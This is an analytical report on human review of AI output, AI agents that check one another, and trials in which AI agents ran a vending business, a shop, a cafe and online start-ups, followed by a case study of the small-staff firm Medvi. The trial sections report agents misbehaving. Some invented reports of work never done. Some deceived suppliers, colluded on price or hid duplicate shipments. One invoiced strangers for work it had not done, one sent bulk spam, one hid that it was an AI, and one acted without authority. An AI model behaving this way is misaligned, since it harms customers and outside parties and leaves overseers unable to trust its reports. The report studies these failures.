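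A firm can get more from human review by checking the tasks where mistakes would do the most harm, or where the AI agent's confidence is lowest, than by checking a random sample. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats the decision to release an answer or escalate it as a statistical problem. The company aims to automate as much as it can while meeting the standards its own experts apply to their work. To set a safe rule for when to escalate, it first needs experts to evaluate some of the AI's answers, and the paper derives a lower bound on how much human effort this takes.

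### How well people review AI output

The arithmetic above assumes that an overseer who looks at an error will recognise it. Experiments suggest that people often don't, and that they sometimes overrule AI when it is right.

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, who combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, a unit that allows unlike tasks to be compared. But across the 171 results from experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Results varied widely between studies. The combination tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those studies may explain this correlation.

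Carelessness probably isn't the whole reason. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people did ten fact-checking tasks with AI advice and averaged 66%, while the AI alone scored 70%. They didn't follow the advice blindly, and they put some effort into the intermediate steps and supporting documents.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested several ways of dividing this kind of work. They paid about 3,500 people online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with a bonus of 35 cents for each correct answer. Participants could search the web, but the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no internet access. It gave a probability that each statement was true.

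| Who decides | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% (73.5% in an earlier round) |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who do not see its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

Handing every case to the AI worked about as well as showing its estimates to people. Agarwal and colleagues got the best results by dividing the cases between people and the AI, and also showing people the AI's estimates then added almost nothing.

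This happened because participants did not simply copy the AI's estimates when it was confident. They would have done better to do so whenever it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. Their main mistake was trusting their own judgment too much. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Professionals may err differently. In an earlier study, Agarwal and other co-authors found that radiologists judged their own accuracy fairly well but gave the AI too little weight.

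Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. That's a sensible way to save effort, but the errors an AI agent doesn't report are likely to be ones where it seemed sure, so an overseer will tend to look least closely where those errors are.

The AI in this experiment is now old. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access and got 86.4% of the statements right by itself. Of the 20 apparent mistakes they examined, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. Under the best arrangement, people would still decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but would add almost nothing to the AI's own accuracy. The estimate assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to the older model's.

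People can also add little because they and the AI know the same things. If both rely on the same web page, the AI's agreement is weak evidence, but a reviewer may count it as a second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake. In the model, a reviewer who correctly allows for the overlap always adds something, however good the AI is. If the reviewer ignores the overlap, the AI does better alone once its ability passes a certain level. When the overlap is severe, that level is the reviewer's own ability. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Moehring suggested that developers could train AI to concentrate on information the person isn't already looking at.

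Fact-checking is only a rough guide to supervising AI agents. Participants in the first round of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment spent about 47 seconds on each statement, and each statement had a known answer, whereas an overseer may have to work out why an agent changed a supplier three weeks ago. Unlike those participants, overseers can learn which tasks go wrong and ask the agent for its records. But people seem to stop reading requests when they are frequent and usually harmless, as Anthropic suspected of Claude Code's users.

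### Who should decide last

Many companies have a person approve the AI's work as the last step. Zhong, in *Optimal Integration* (2025), asks when that is the best order. Each reviewer, human or machine, corrects some errors and introduces new ones by changing work that was right. Zhong recommends scoring each reviewer by its ability to correct errors relative to the new errors it makes, and putting the highest scorer last.

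Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive and 100 are wrong. A person corrects 60% of the wrong ones but spoils 5% of the right ones, for a score of 12 (60 divided by 5). An AI reviewer corrects 40% and spoils 1%, for a score of 40. If the person goes first, 85 invoices are wrong after the first review and about 60 after the second. If the AI goes first, 69 are wrong after the first review and about 74 after the second, so the person's review increases the number of errors. The person corrects more errors than the AI in either order, but when the person goes last, no later review corrects the invoices they spoil.

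Suppose reviewers A and B correct shares *c*A and *c*B of the errors they see and spoil shares *s*A and *s*B of the correct work. The order A then B leaves a smaller share of errors than B then A by *s*A × *c*B − *s*B × *c*A. This difference is positive exactly when *c*B/*s*B is greater than *c*A/*s*A, however many errors there were at the start. The example assumes that each reviewer's rates are the same in either position, which may not hold if both catch the same obvious errors or if people try less hard when they know someone will check their work.

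Zhong's rule gives a reason for Agarwal and colleagues' result. Their participants overruled confident and mostly correct estimates, so they introduced many new errors when they had the last word. A reviewer who changes nothing adds no errors but corrects none either. A firm should probably give the final review to someone who rarely intervenes and is usually right when they do. That person might not be the most experienced or the one who finds the most faults. The rule covers only accuracy, and a company may still want a person's signature at the end for other reasons.

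### AI agents that check one another

AI agents can also do the checking. Suppose an AI checker reads every task, catches 80% of the unreported errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct work. The overseer spends 6 minutes on each flagged task and still answers escalations, which arise on 2% of tasks. One person can then supervise 27 AI agents, compared with 17 under the 5% sample. The checker misses about 14 of the 68 weekly unreported errors, whereas the sample missed about 41 of 43. On these numbers, AI checking is a large improvement and a better use of the overseer's time.

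Much depends on the 80% figure, which assumes that the checker can detect what the other AI agents missed. If it shares half of their blind spots, as copies of one model might, about 41 errors get through. The overseer then has fewer flags to review and might conclude that the work has improved.

An AI supervisor may also be less useful for answering questions than for catching slips. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a firm never uses AI as both worker and solver, because a solver with the same knowledge would get stuck on the same problems. Their main model has only one AI, but they note that weaker and stronger AIs can coexist if the weaker ones need much less computing power. A firm could then have weaker AI agents pass the problems they can't solve to a stronger one, and a person would see only the problems that neither could solve.

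Having AI agents check one another's work also depends on the checkers continuing to do it. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms, set to compete with one another, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. AI agents that are all rewarded for finishing tasks might similarly learn to approve one another's work without checking it, though the experiments involved prices, not reviews.

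Klein and Wieczorek discuss Williamson's 1967 model, in which each layer of management passes on only part of what the people at the top intended. If 90% survives each layer, 73% is left after three. Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI could reduce this loss through automatic reports. If 98% survived each layer, 94% would be left after three, and larger hierarchies would become practical. But these reports can include only what some system has recorded, so errors that no AI agent noticed may be missing at every level.

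AI agents did almost all of the work in Vaccaro and colleagues' own study. The agents screened 15,495 records, kept 2,403 for full review and extracted the results from 420 papers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each of these three stages. They also had an AI agent built on a different family of models audit a random sample at each stage, and it largely agreed with the original decisions. They caution that agreement does not establish accuracy, because models from different families may still make similar errors, and they call for larger independent audits. A sample of 30 papers is so small that even if the researchers had found no mistakes in it, the true error rate at that stage could still have been nearly 10%.

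## What happened when AI agents were put in charge of businesses

Since early 2025 a few organisations have let AI agents run small businesses with real money and customers. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI, was involved in most of these businesses. Almost all of them have lost money. The main exception is a vending business in Anthropic's offices, which, unlike most of the others, had a steady supply of customers.

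### The vending machines

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a vending business that began as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. An AI agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Staff from Andon Labs filled the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also played the part of the wholesaler.

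Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. Anthropic reported that Claudius agreed the discount made little sense and announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days.

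In the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It added a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius still could not pay for anything, so a person had to check every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them.

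Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. In one message, it miscalculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots, which is a weakness one would expect when copies of a model check each other.

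People had to step in when customers made odd requests. Both AI agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. An employee also convinced Claudius that staff had elected a colleague as chief executive, and the people running the trial had to put Cash back in charge.

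Even so, this is the best evidence that an AI agent can run a business at a profit. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's AI agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. By June 2026, co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying he didn't think people could run the vending business much better, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Petersson has an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic's figures also show improvement.

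The profit came under easy conditions, though. The customers worked in the building, and many of them enjoyed the experiment. People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Andon Labs bought a laser engraver to put logos on the metal cubes. Anthropic does not say whether it deducted the cost of the labor, the engraver or running the models from the profits. If not, Claudius's profit is closer to a gross margin, the gap between what a shop pays for its goods and what it sells them for.

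Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break the system in their own newsroom. One AI agent ran the kiosk, another acted as chief executive, and they started with $1,000. The kiosk ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money, as Futurism recounts. The reporters had talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Because they were trying to make it fail, the losses are weak evidence of how it would do in ordinary trade, though any shop open to the public will have a few customers who try the same thing.

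### A shop and a café

In Andon Labs' next trials, the AI agents had to find their own customers. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district run by an AI agent called Luna. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started with $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock of books, candles and games, set the prices and hours, and commissioned a mural. It also hired two full-time workers to look after the shop. SFist (2026) reported that Luna then failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

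The founders told reporters from the start that they did not expect the shop to make much money. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, or $270,000 over the three-year lease, nearly three times Luna's budget. The shop has to make about $250 a day over the cost of its goods to cover rent, before paying its workers. By August it had made sales but no profit. In September, a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's summary.

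In August Andon Market dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, which made headlines as the first time an AI boss had fired someone. According to Stan's account of the conversation logs, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no action on the worker's contract. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

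The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by Mona, an AI agent built on Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how it arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas made the coffee and took Mona's instructions over Slack. Swedish labour inspectors looked into the café and passed it, according to Lichtenberg.

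Mona ordered supplies badly, buying 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of these events in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

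By early May the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though some of the spending was on setup. In its first two months, when Gemini 3.1 Pro was running it, the café spent about $15,000 with suppliers, before rent or wages, and made $9,000 in sales.

Andon Labs has since changed the AI model, but the café still loses money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model alone equal or exceed the takings. With so few sales, the café would lose money even if Mona ordered exactly the right amount of stock.

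### Businesses started from nothing

The newest trial had no physical premises or staff. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had three of the strongest available models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that each one received a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and the ability to create further AI agents. The AI agents could not send unsolicited messages, and within 24 hours they had to deliver something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

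All 15 businesses lost money. These figures are worked out from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by profit, so GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything. All 15 businesses lost money, which means that doing nothing would have produced a better result. Astra seems to have realized this, since it concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice. Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report that gives revenue of $698. Claude's businesses lost more money, but only they showed much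 sign of finding buyers. Two of them made four sales each: Rescheck Desk and a business that, judging by its name, sold letters and other services from Santa. The test lasted only 77 hours, and most new businesses run by people would also be losing money after three days.

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests AI agents, set fewer rules, and its agent behaved worse. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours with $350, a computer and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible. It made some sensible changes to the software, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

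For the follow-up, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it instead invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a web forum and sent them bulk email. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and shut down the email accounts. It had spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on the businesses' purchases.

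In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, for the podcast *Shell Game* and staffed it with AI agents from a commercial platform, including its chief executive and head of technology. The agents could email, phone and message one another, while Ratliff set them up, gave them work and paid the bills. Ratliff wrote in *Wired* that November that the agents did nothing until someone prompted them, and then reported user tests and development work that had never happened. When Ratliff joked about a staff outing, they kept planning it until they used up their prepaid credits. With technical help from a Stanford student, the company did produce a working prototype of a website that wastes time online on its user's behalf.

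None of these start-ups reported a profit. Some companies with very few staff and a lot of AI, such as Medvi, do make money, but people run them and use AI as a tool.

### A simulated year

The same models do much better in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the site. It has to find suppliers and bargain with them by email, and some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, about 31 times its starting balance. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month.

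A newer model doesn't always score higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, but Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5's $11,182. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It had read the paper about the benchmark and spent much of the year suspecting a test, even taking a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. Yet in the real trial a few weeks later, it made 11 of the 12 sales.

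The simulation probably makes AI agents look more capable than they are, because it supplies the customers. Fable recalled from the paper that each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a number for how strongly buyers react to price, so a model that stocks sensible products at sensible prices will sell them. Claudius also had ready customers, in an office full of people walking past the fridge. The café, the shop and the online businesses had to persuade strangers to come, and most have struggled to do so. On this evidence, AI agents can already handle buying and pricing in a simple business that has customers, but they are much worse at finding customers.

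### What went wrong, and what has improved

Many of the failures come from lost memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a business that runs for months produces far more. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said Mona placed duplicate orders because it forgot old ones once they had dropped out of the window. Luna forgot its attendance policy in much the same way. In June, an AI agent called Vendo took requests from about 25 *Fortune* journalists for conference supplies. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before.

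Better records help with this, and newer models seem to use them well when the job is simple. The best performers on Vending-Bench 2 keep working at a steady rate through a simulated year of 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Running a café is more like doing many tasks at once. After the Vendo episode, Lukas Petersson thought that an AI agent does very well with one task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

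AI agents have probably improved most by becoming less gullible. Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, which Anthropic suspects came from its training to be helpful. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and it wasn't fooled by a letter from the hotel that an editor had forged to make a request look official. But the people testing Vendo had a few days at most, and The Wall Street Journal's reporters still got free goods out of the improved version of Claudius.

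There is less evidence that AI agents have improved at acting without a prompt. In 2025 Claudius passed up the Irn-Bru sale. In 2026 Luna let the lateness continue for months, and in Bottleneck Labs' trial a model called Muse slept for more than 40 of the 72 hours. Astra's caution in December may be another example, although it's hard to call that a mistake when every business that tried harder lost more. If an agent acts only when asked, its overseer has to notice every problem, which takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

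Concealment may be getting worse. Luna chose not to tell some job applicants that it was an AI if it thought this would put them off, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. On Vending-Bench, newer and more profitable models deceive their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that in an earlier round, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

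These results could overstate how readily models would lie to a real supplier, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation, as Fable did, may treat lying as part of the game. But Qwen's invoices went to real people. Deception by an AI agent can harm people who never chose to deal with it, while too much trust mostly loses its owner's money.

### Missing comparisons

It is hard to say how much of this is the AI agents' fault, because none of these trials put a person in charge of the same business with the same budget. A human manager might also have lost money on a Union Street gift shop at $7,500 a month, or on a new café in a city that already has many. Vending, coffee and gifts all have thin margins, so a few bad orders can wipe out the profit. An AI agent might do better in a business where one sale brings in thousands of dollars, but it might also do worse, because a single mistake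 would cost more.

Nearly all of the evidence also comes from one company, Andon Labs. Y Combinator, which invested in the start-up, lists a team of ten in its profile, *Andon Labs*, and describes the business as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In September the company began opening its platform to others. Andon Labs gains publicity whether an AI agent succeeds or makes a mistake such as ordering 6,000 napkins, so its reports could be biased towards either success or failure. It has published many embarrassing failures, which is a reason to trust its accounts of what happened, though perhaps not to treat them as typical. The publicity also brings in customers. Luna wrote in an online post, *On Running a Real Business*, that some people came because they were curious about the AI, and that this wouldn't sustain a three-year lease.

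There could be profitable AI-run firms that nobody has heard of. Someone who had found a way for AI agents to make money online would have little reason to tell competitors. People whose AI agents lost a few hundred dollars don't usually report it either.

### How autonomous the businesses were

People supplied the legal and financial arrangements for all these businesses. Operators and reporters still often call the businesses autonomous, and Lukas Petersson says they have no human decision-makers.

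| Business | Premises | Who employed the workers | Money | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vending business | Anthropic's offices | Anthropic and Andon Labs | A person checked each purchase | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs signed the lease | Andon Labs | Andon Labs' credit card | Andon Labs |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs signed the lease | Presumably Andon Labs | A budget from Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
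| The 15 online businesses | None | No workers | Accounts and cards on Andon Labs' platform | Andon Labs |
| HurumoAI | None | No workers at first | Ratliff paid | Ratliff |

The last column follows mostly from the others, since whoever pays for the model and the card can cut them off without the AI agent's agreement. A *Fortune* journalist once asked Vendo to terminate itself and give control back to a person, and Vendo refused. That was arguably right, because the journalist was a customer with no authority to shut it down. Refusing its owner would be much more worrying, though the owner could still switch it off.

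How much the businesses delegated to AI varied by decision. Luna chose Andon Market's stock and brand without asking, which puts those decisions in the highest grade of delegation, where AI sets the plan. Claudius set prices by itself but needed a person for every purchase, so its buying was in the approval grade. Dismissing a worker turned out to need approval as well. Luna had said in its online post that it could "technically" fire employees, and that if the shop failed, the failure would be its own because no engineers were secretly in control. In August, however, Andon Labs noticed the problem, told Luna to look at it and made the final decision.

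Andon Labs, an AI testing company, employs Andon Market's workers itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Anyone counting the shop's staff would therefore have to look at Andon Labs' payroll.

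## What a small headcount does and does not measure

Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, is the usual example of a very large business with almost no staff. Matthew Gallagher started it at home in Los Angeles in September 2024 with $20,000. Its two employees are Gallagher and his brother Elliot. In 2025, its first full year, it had sales of $401 million and a net profit margin of 16.2%, according to figures PYMNTS takes from *The New York Times*. Hims & Hers, an older and larger company in the same trade, is the natural comparison.

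| | Medvi | Hims & Hers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2025 | $401 million | $2.4 billion |
| Employees | 2 | 2,442 |
| Sales per employee | $200.5 million | about $983,000 |
| Net profit margin | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Net profit | about $65 million | about $132 million |
| Net profit per employee | about $32.5 million | about $54,000 |

Medvi's sales per employee are about 200 times those of Hims & Hers. But this measure divides all of a company's sales by only the number of workers on its payroll. Medvi's profit was about $65 million, so it spent about $336 million, and two salaries can't have been much of that.

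The sales figures are probably sound, though Medvi's are less certain. Buntz (2026) notes in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* that *The Times* said it had seen the company's accounts. Some readers still thought Medvi's website had too little traffic for the sales it reported. Unlike Hims & Hers, which is a listed company, Medvi doesn't have to publish audited accounts.

The "$1.8 billion" figure that many people also associate with Medvi is its projected sales for 2026, not its valuation. The Decoder's *Telehealth startup Medvi generated billions in revenue with AI-powered fake advertising* wrongly treated it as money already earned. The billion-dollar valuation in Altman's forecast would be about 15 times Medvi's 2025 profit, which is possible for a company growing this fast but hard to justify if regulators might stop its main product.

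### The people on other payrolls

Medvi kept the brand, website, advertising, checkout and customer service. It paid two companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, to supply the doctors, prescriptions, pharmacies, shipping and regulatory compliance. CareValidate advertises these services as a package, with a nationwide network of clinicians, for anyone who wants to start a digital health business. Medvi also used contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies.

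Nobody has published the number of people who do this work for Medvi, but a rough estimate is possible. OpenLoop reports 2,000 licensed clinicians and more than a million patients a month, or about 500 patients per clinician. Medvi had 250,000 customers at the end of 2025. If all of them counted as OpenLoop patients every month, they would take up the equivalent of 500 clinicians. OpenLoop also has more than 300 staff of its own, according to the Greater Des Moines Partnership's *Growth of Local Startup OpenLoop Leads to Recognition in Health Technology Industry*. Since Medvi's customers would be about a quarter of OpenLoop's patients, its share of those staff would be about 75. If only a third of Medvi's customers counted as patients in a given month, the totals would be about 167 clinicians and 25 staff.

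So the work probably took a few hundred people, not counting anyone who mixed the drugs, shipped them or made the advertisements. Dividing Medvi's sales by these people plus its own two employees gives between $700,000 and $2.1 million per person, which is comparable to Hims & Hers. This estimate is crude because OpenLoop's figures are for a different date from Medvi's, some of OpenLoop's clinicians probably work part-time, and CareValidate's network handled some of the patients. The Hims & Hers headcount is also incomplete, because the company uses clinicians from affiliated medical groups. But even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three, most of the 200-fold gap exists because the people doing Medvi's work are on other companies' payrolls.

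### The FDA's warning and the invented doctors

In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent warning letters to 30 telehealth companies, which arrange medical care online. The letters concerned compounded versions of GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Wegovy and Zepbound. A pharmacy prepares a compounded drug itself, and the FDA does not review its safety, effectiveness or quality before it goes on sale. In its announcement, the FDA complained mainly that the companies had implied their products were the same as approved drugs and had put their own names on the products as if they had made them.

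Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among the 30. According to Buntz, the letter to Medvi, dated 20 February, objected to claims such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®". It warned that the government could seize products or seek a court order if Medvi didn't fix the problems.

Journalists found other problems with the advertising. On 3 April, Buntz searched Facebook's advertising library for "medvi" and found more than 5,000 active advertisements, many of them from doctors who apparently did not exist, including one called "Professor Albust Dongledore". An osteopath listed on Medvi's website told *Futurism* in 2025 that they had nothing to do with the company. The site had also shown before-and-after photographs of patients in which AI had put new faces on old pictures from the internet. Gallagher admitted to *The Times* that the first version of the site used such photographs.

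Medvi responded in an April statement that the FDA's letter was really about medvi.io, a site belonging to an affiliate, an outside marketer paid for each customer it sends. Medvi said it had itself "never received a letter from the FDA". Buntz points out that the letter was addressed to Medvi LLC and used a Medvi email address. Medvi also said it had only recently learned of advertisements showing doctors who might be AI-generated, and had now banned those advertisements. Gallagher told *Business Insider* that affiliates accounted for "maybe 30%" of the advertising.

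Harrison Dupré asked Medvi which affiliate had taken over medvi.io and when, but got no reply (*AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*). A page on Medvi's main website still showed AI-generated doctors in Medvi lab coats and a bottle of tirzepatide tablets, a form of the drug for which there is no evidence that it causes weight loss.

### The lawsuits

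*The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) lists four federal lawsuits and one state case involving Medvi by early April. Two of the federal cases are about text messages sent to people on the national Do Not Call list. Medvi did not respond to the earlier one, and the plaintiff later withdrew it. In the other, Medvi denied sending unlawful messages.

A third federal case, filed in March 2026, accuses Medvi of paying affiliates to send spam with false sender details. It seeks $1,000 per email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. If 100,000 people each won for a single email, Medvi would owe $100 million, which is more than its 2025 profit. The fourth case accuses OpenLoop and a pharmacy of selling worthless tirzepatide tablets. The plaintiff bought the tablets through Medvi, but Medvi is not a defendant. OpenLoop describes its role as software and administrative support, and says independent clinicians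 decide what to prescribe.

The state case is the most informative about how Medvi grew. The Offer, a Canadian marketing company, sued over two unpaid invoices worth about $1.06 million. Gallagher swore in a declaration that Medvi had the money but was choosing not to pay after a competitor bought The Offer's business. Because Gallagher had personally guaranteed the payments, it was easy in this dispute to identify someone to answer for the company, and in March a judge allowed The Offer to secure its claim against the assets of both Medvi and Gallagher.

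No regulator appears to have taken further public action against Medvi since then. The FDA continued its campaign in June with letters to 25 more sellers, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026).

### Whether a larger staff would have helped

Some of Medvi's failures look like those of a company with too few people. Companies have legal departments partly so that someone reads a lawsuit when it arrives. Medvi's customer service chatbot also invented products and prices, and Gallagher honoured the prices. PYMNTS concludes that the founder of such a company becomes the only person who can catch its mistakes, at any hour and whatever the company's size.

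Checking the advertisements wouldn't have taken many people, though. At two minutes each, one person could look at 5,000 advertisements in about four working weeks. A company with $65 million in profit could easily have paid for that, or had an AI agent flag every advertisement that featured a doctor. Medvi seems to have lacked incentive more than staff, since the advertisements were bringing in customers.

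Gallagher did know about the altered photographs. An employee who also knew could have objected, refused to publish them or told a regulator. That might have worked, but it would have depended on the employee being willing to risk their job and on the owner listening.

Hims & Hers had 2,442 employees who could have objected to its practices, and it is also in legal trouble. On 29 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Utah and Los Angeles County sued the company. They allege that it shared customers' health information with advertising platforms, including Meta and Snap, after promising to keep it private (AHLA, *FTC Sues Hims & Hers for Allegedly Misleading Consumers About Privacy, Billing*, 2026). They also accuse it of enrolling people in prescription subscriptions without their informed consent and making it needlessly hard to cancel (The Fashion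 Law, *As GLP-1s Transform Telehealth, the FTC Takes Aim at Hims*). Hims & Hers called the claims "baseless" (Hughes, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*, 2026). Five more states joined the suit in November (FTC, 2026).

The FDA had also targeted Hims & Hers in 2025, months before it wrote to Medvi, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*. Palmer and Koblitz (2026) write in *The Government's Warning Shot* that a semaglutide pill from Hims & Hers likely prompted the agency's threat against sellers of copycat drugs in February 2026.

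This evidence is enough to reject the idea that a large staff keeps a company honest, but not to conclude that headcount makes no difference. The accusations are of different kinds, courts have not ruled on most of them, and regulators have more reason to pursue a company with six times the sales. A better test would compare violations per customer across many sellers of the same drugs. It could start with the 55 companies that got FDA letters in 2026, but it would also need to include sellers that got none.

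### How much of Medvi's size is due to AI

Gallagher used AI to write the website's code and text, make the advertisements, monitor the business and answer customers. Some of this must have saved a lot of labour. If each of 250,000 customers asked a question every two months and each answer took ten minutes, answering them would take about 21,000 hours a month, or full-time work for about 130 people.

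Medvi's headcount of two doesn't separate the effects of AI and outsourcing. AI reduced the number of people needed to run the whole business, and outsourcing kept the others off Medvi's payroll. Medvi could have had two employees without any AI by hiring a call centre and an advertising agency, but its profit would have been lower.

A small headcount also doesn't explain why Medvi sold so much. The complaint against OpenLoop describes at least a dozen nearly identical online shops using the same suppliers, and they could all have bought the same AI tools. Hims & Hers and others had used this business model for nearly a decade. Medvi opened during a shortage of GLP-1 drugs, when the law gave pharmacies more freedom to copy them. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Sellers have since relied on "personalised" versions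 with added ingredients such as vitamin B12.

Affiliates probably brought in a large share of Medvi's sales. The Offer said in its lawsuit that it brought Medvi "tens of millions of dollars" in revenue a month. If that means $20 million, eight months in 2025 would come to $160 million, or 40% of the year's sales. The Offer was suing for its fees, so it had reason to exaggerate its contribution, and the monthly figure may not have held all year. But even if affiliates brought in only a fifth of sales, Medvi would owe much of its growth to other people's marketing.

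### Very small firms before and after 2022

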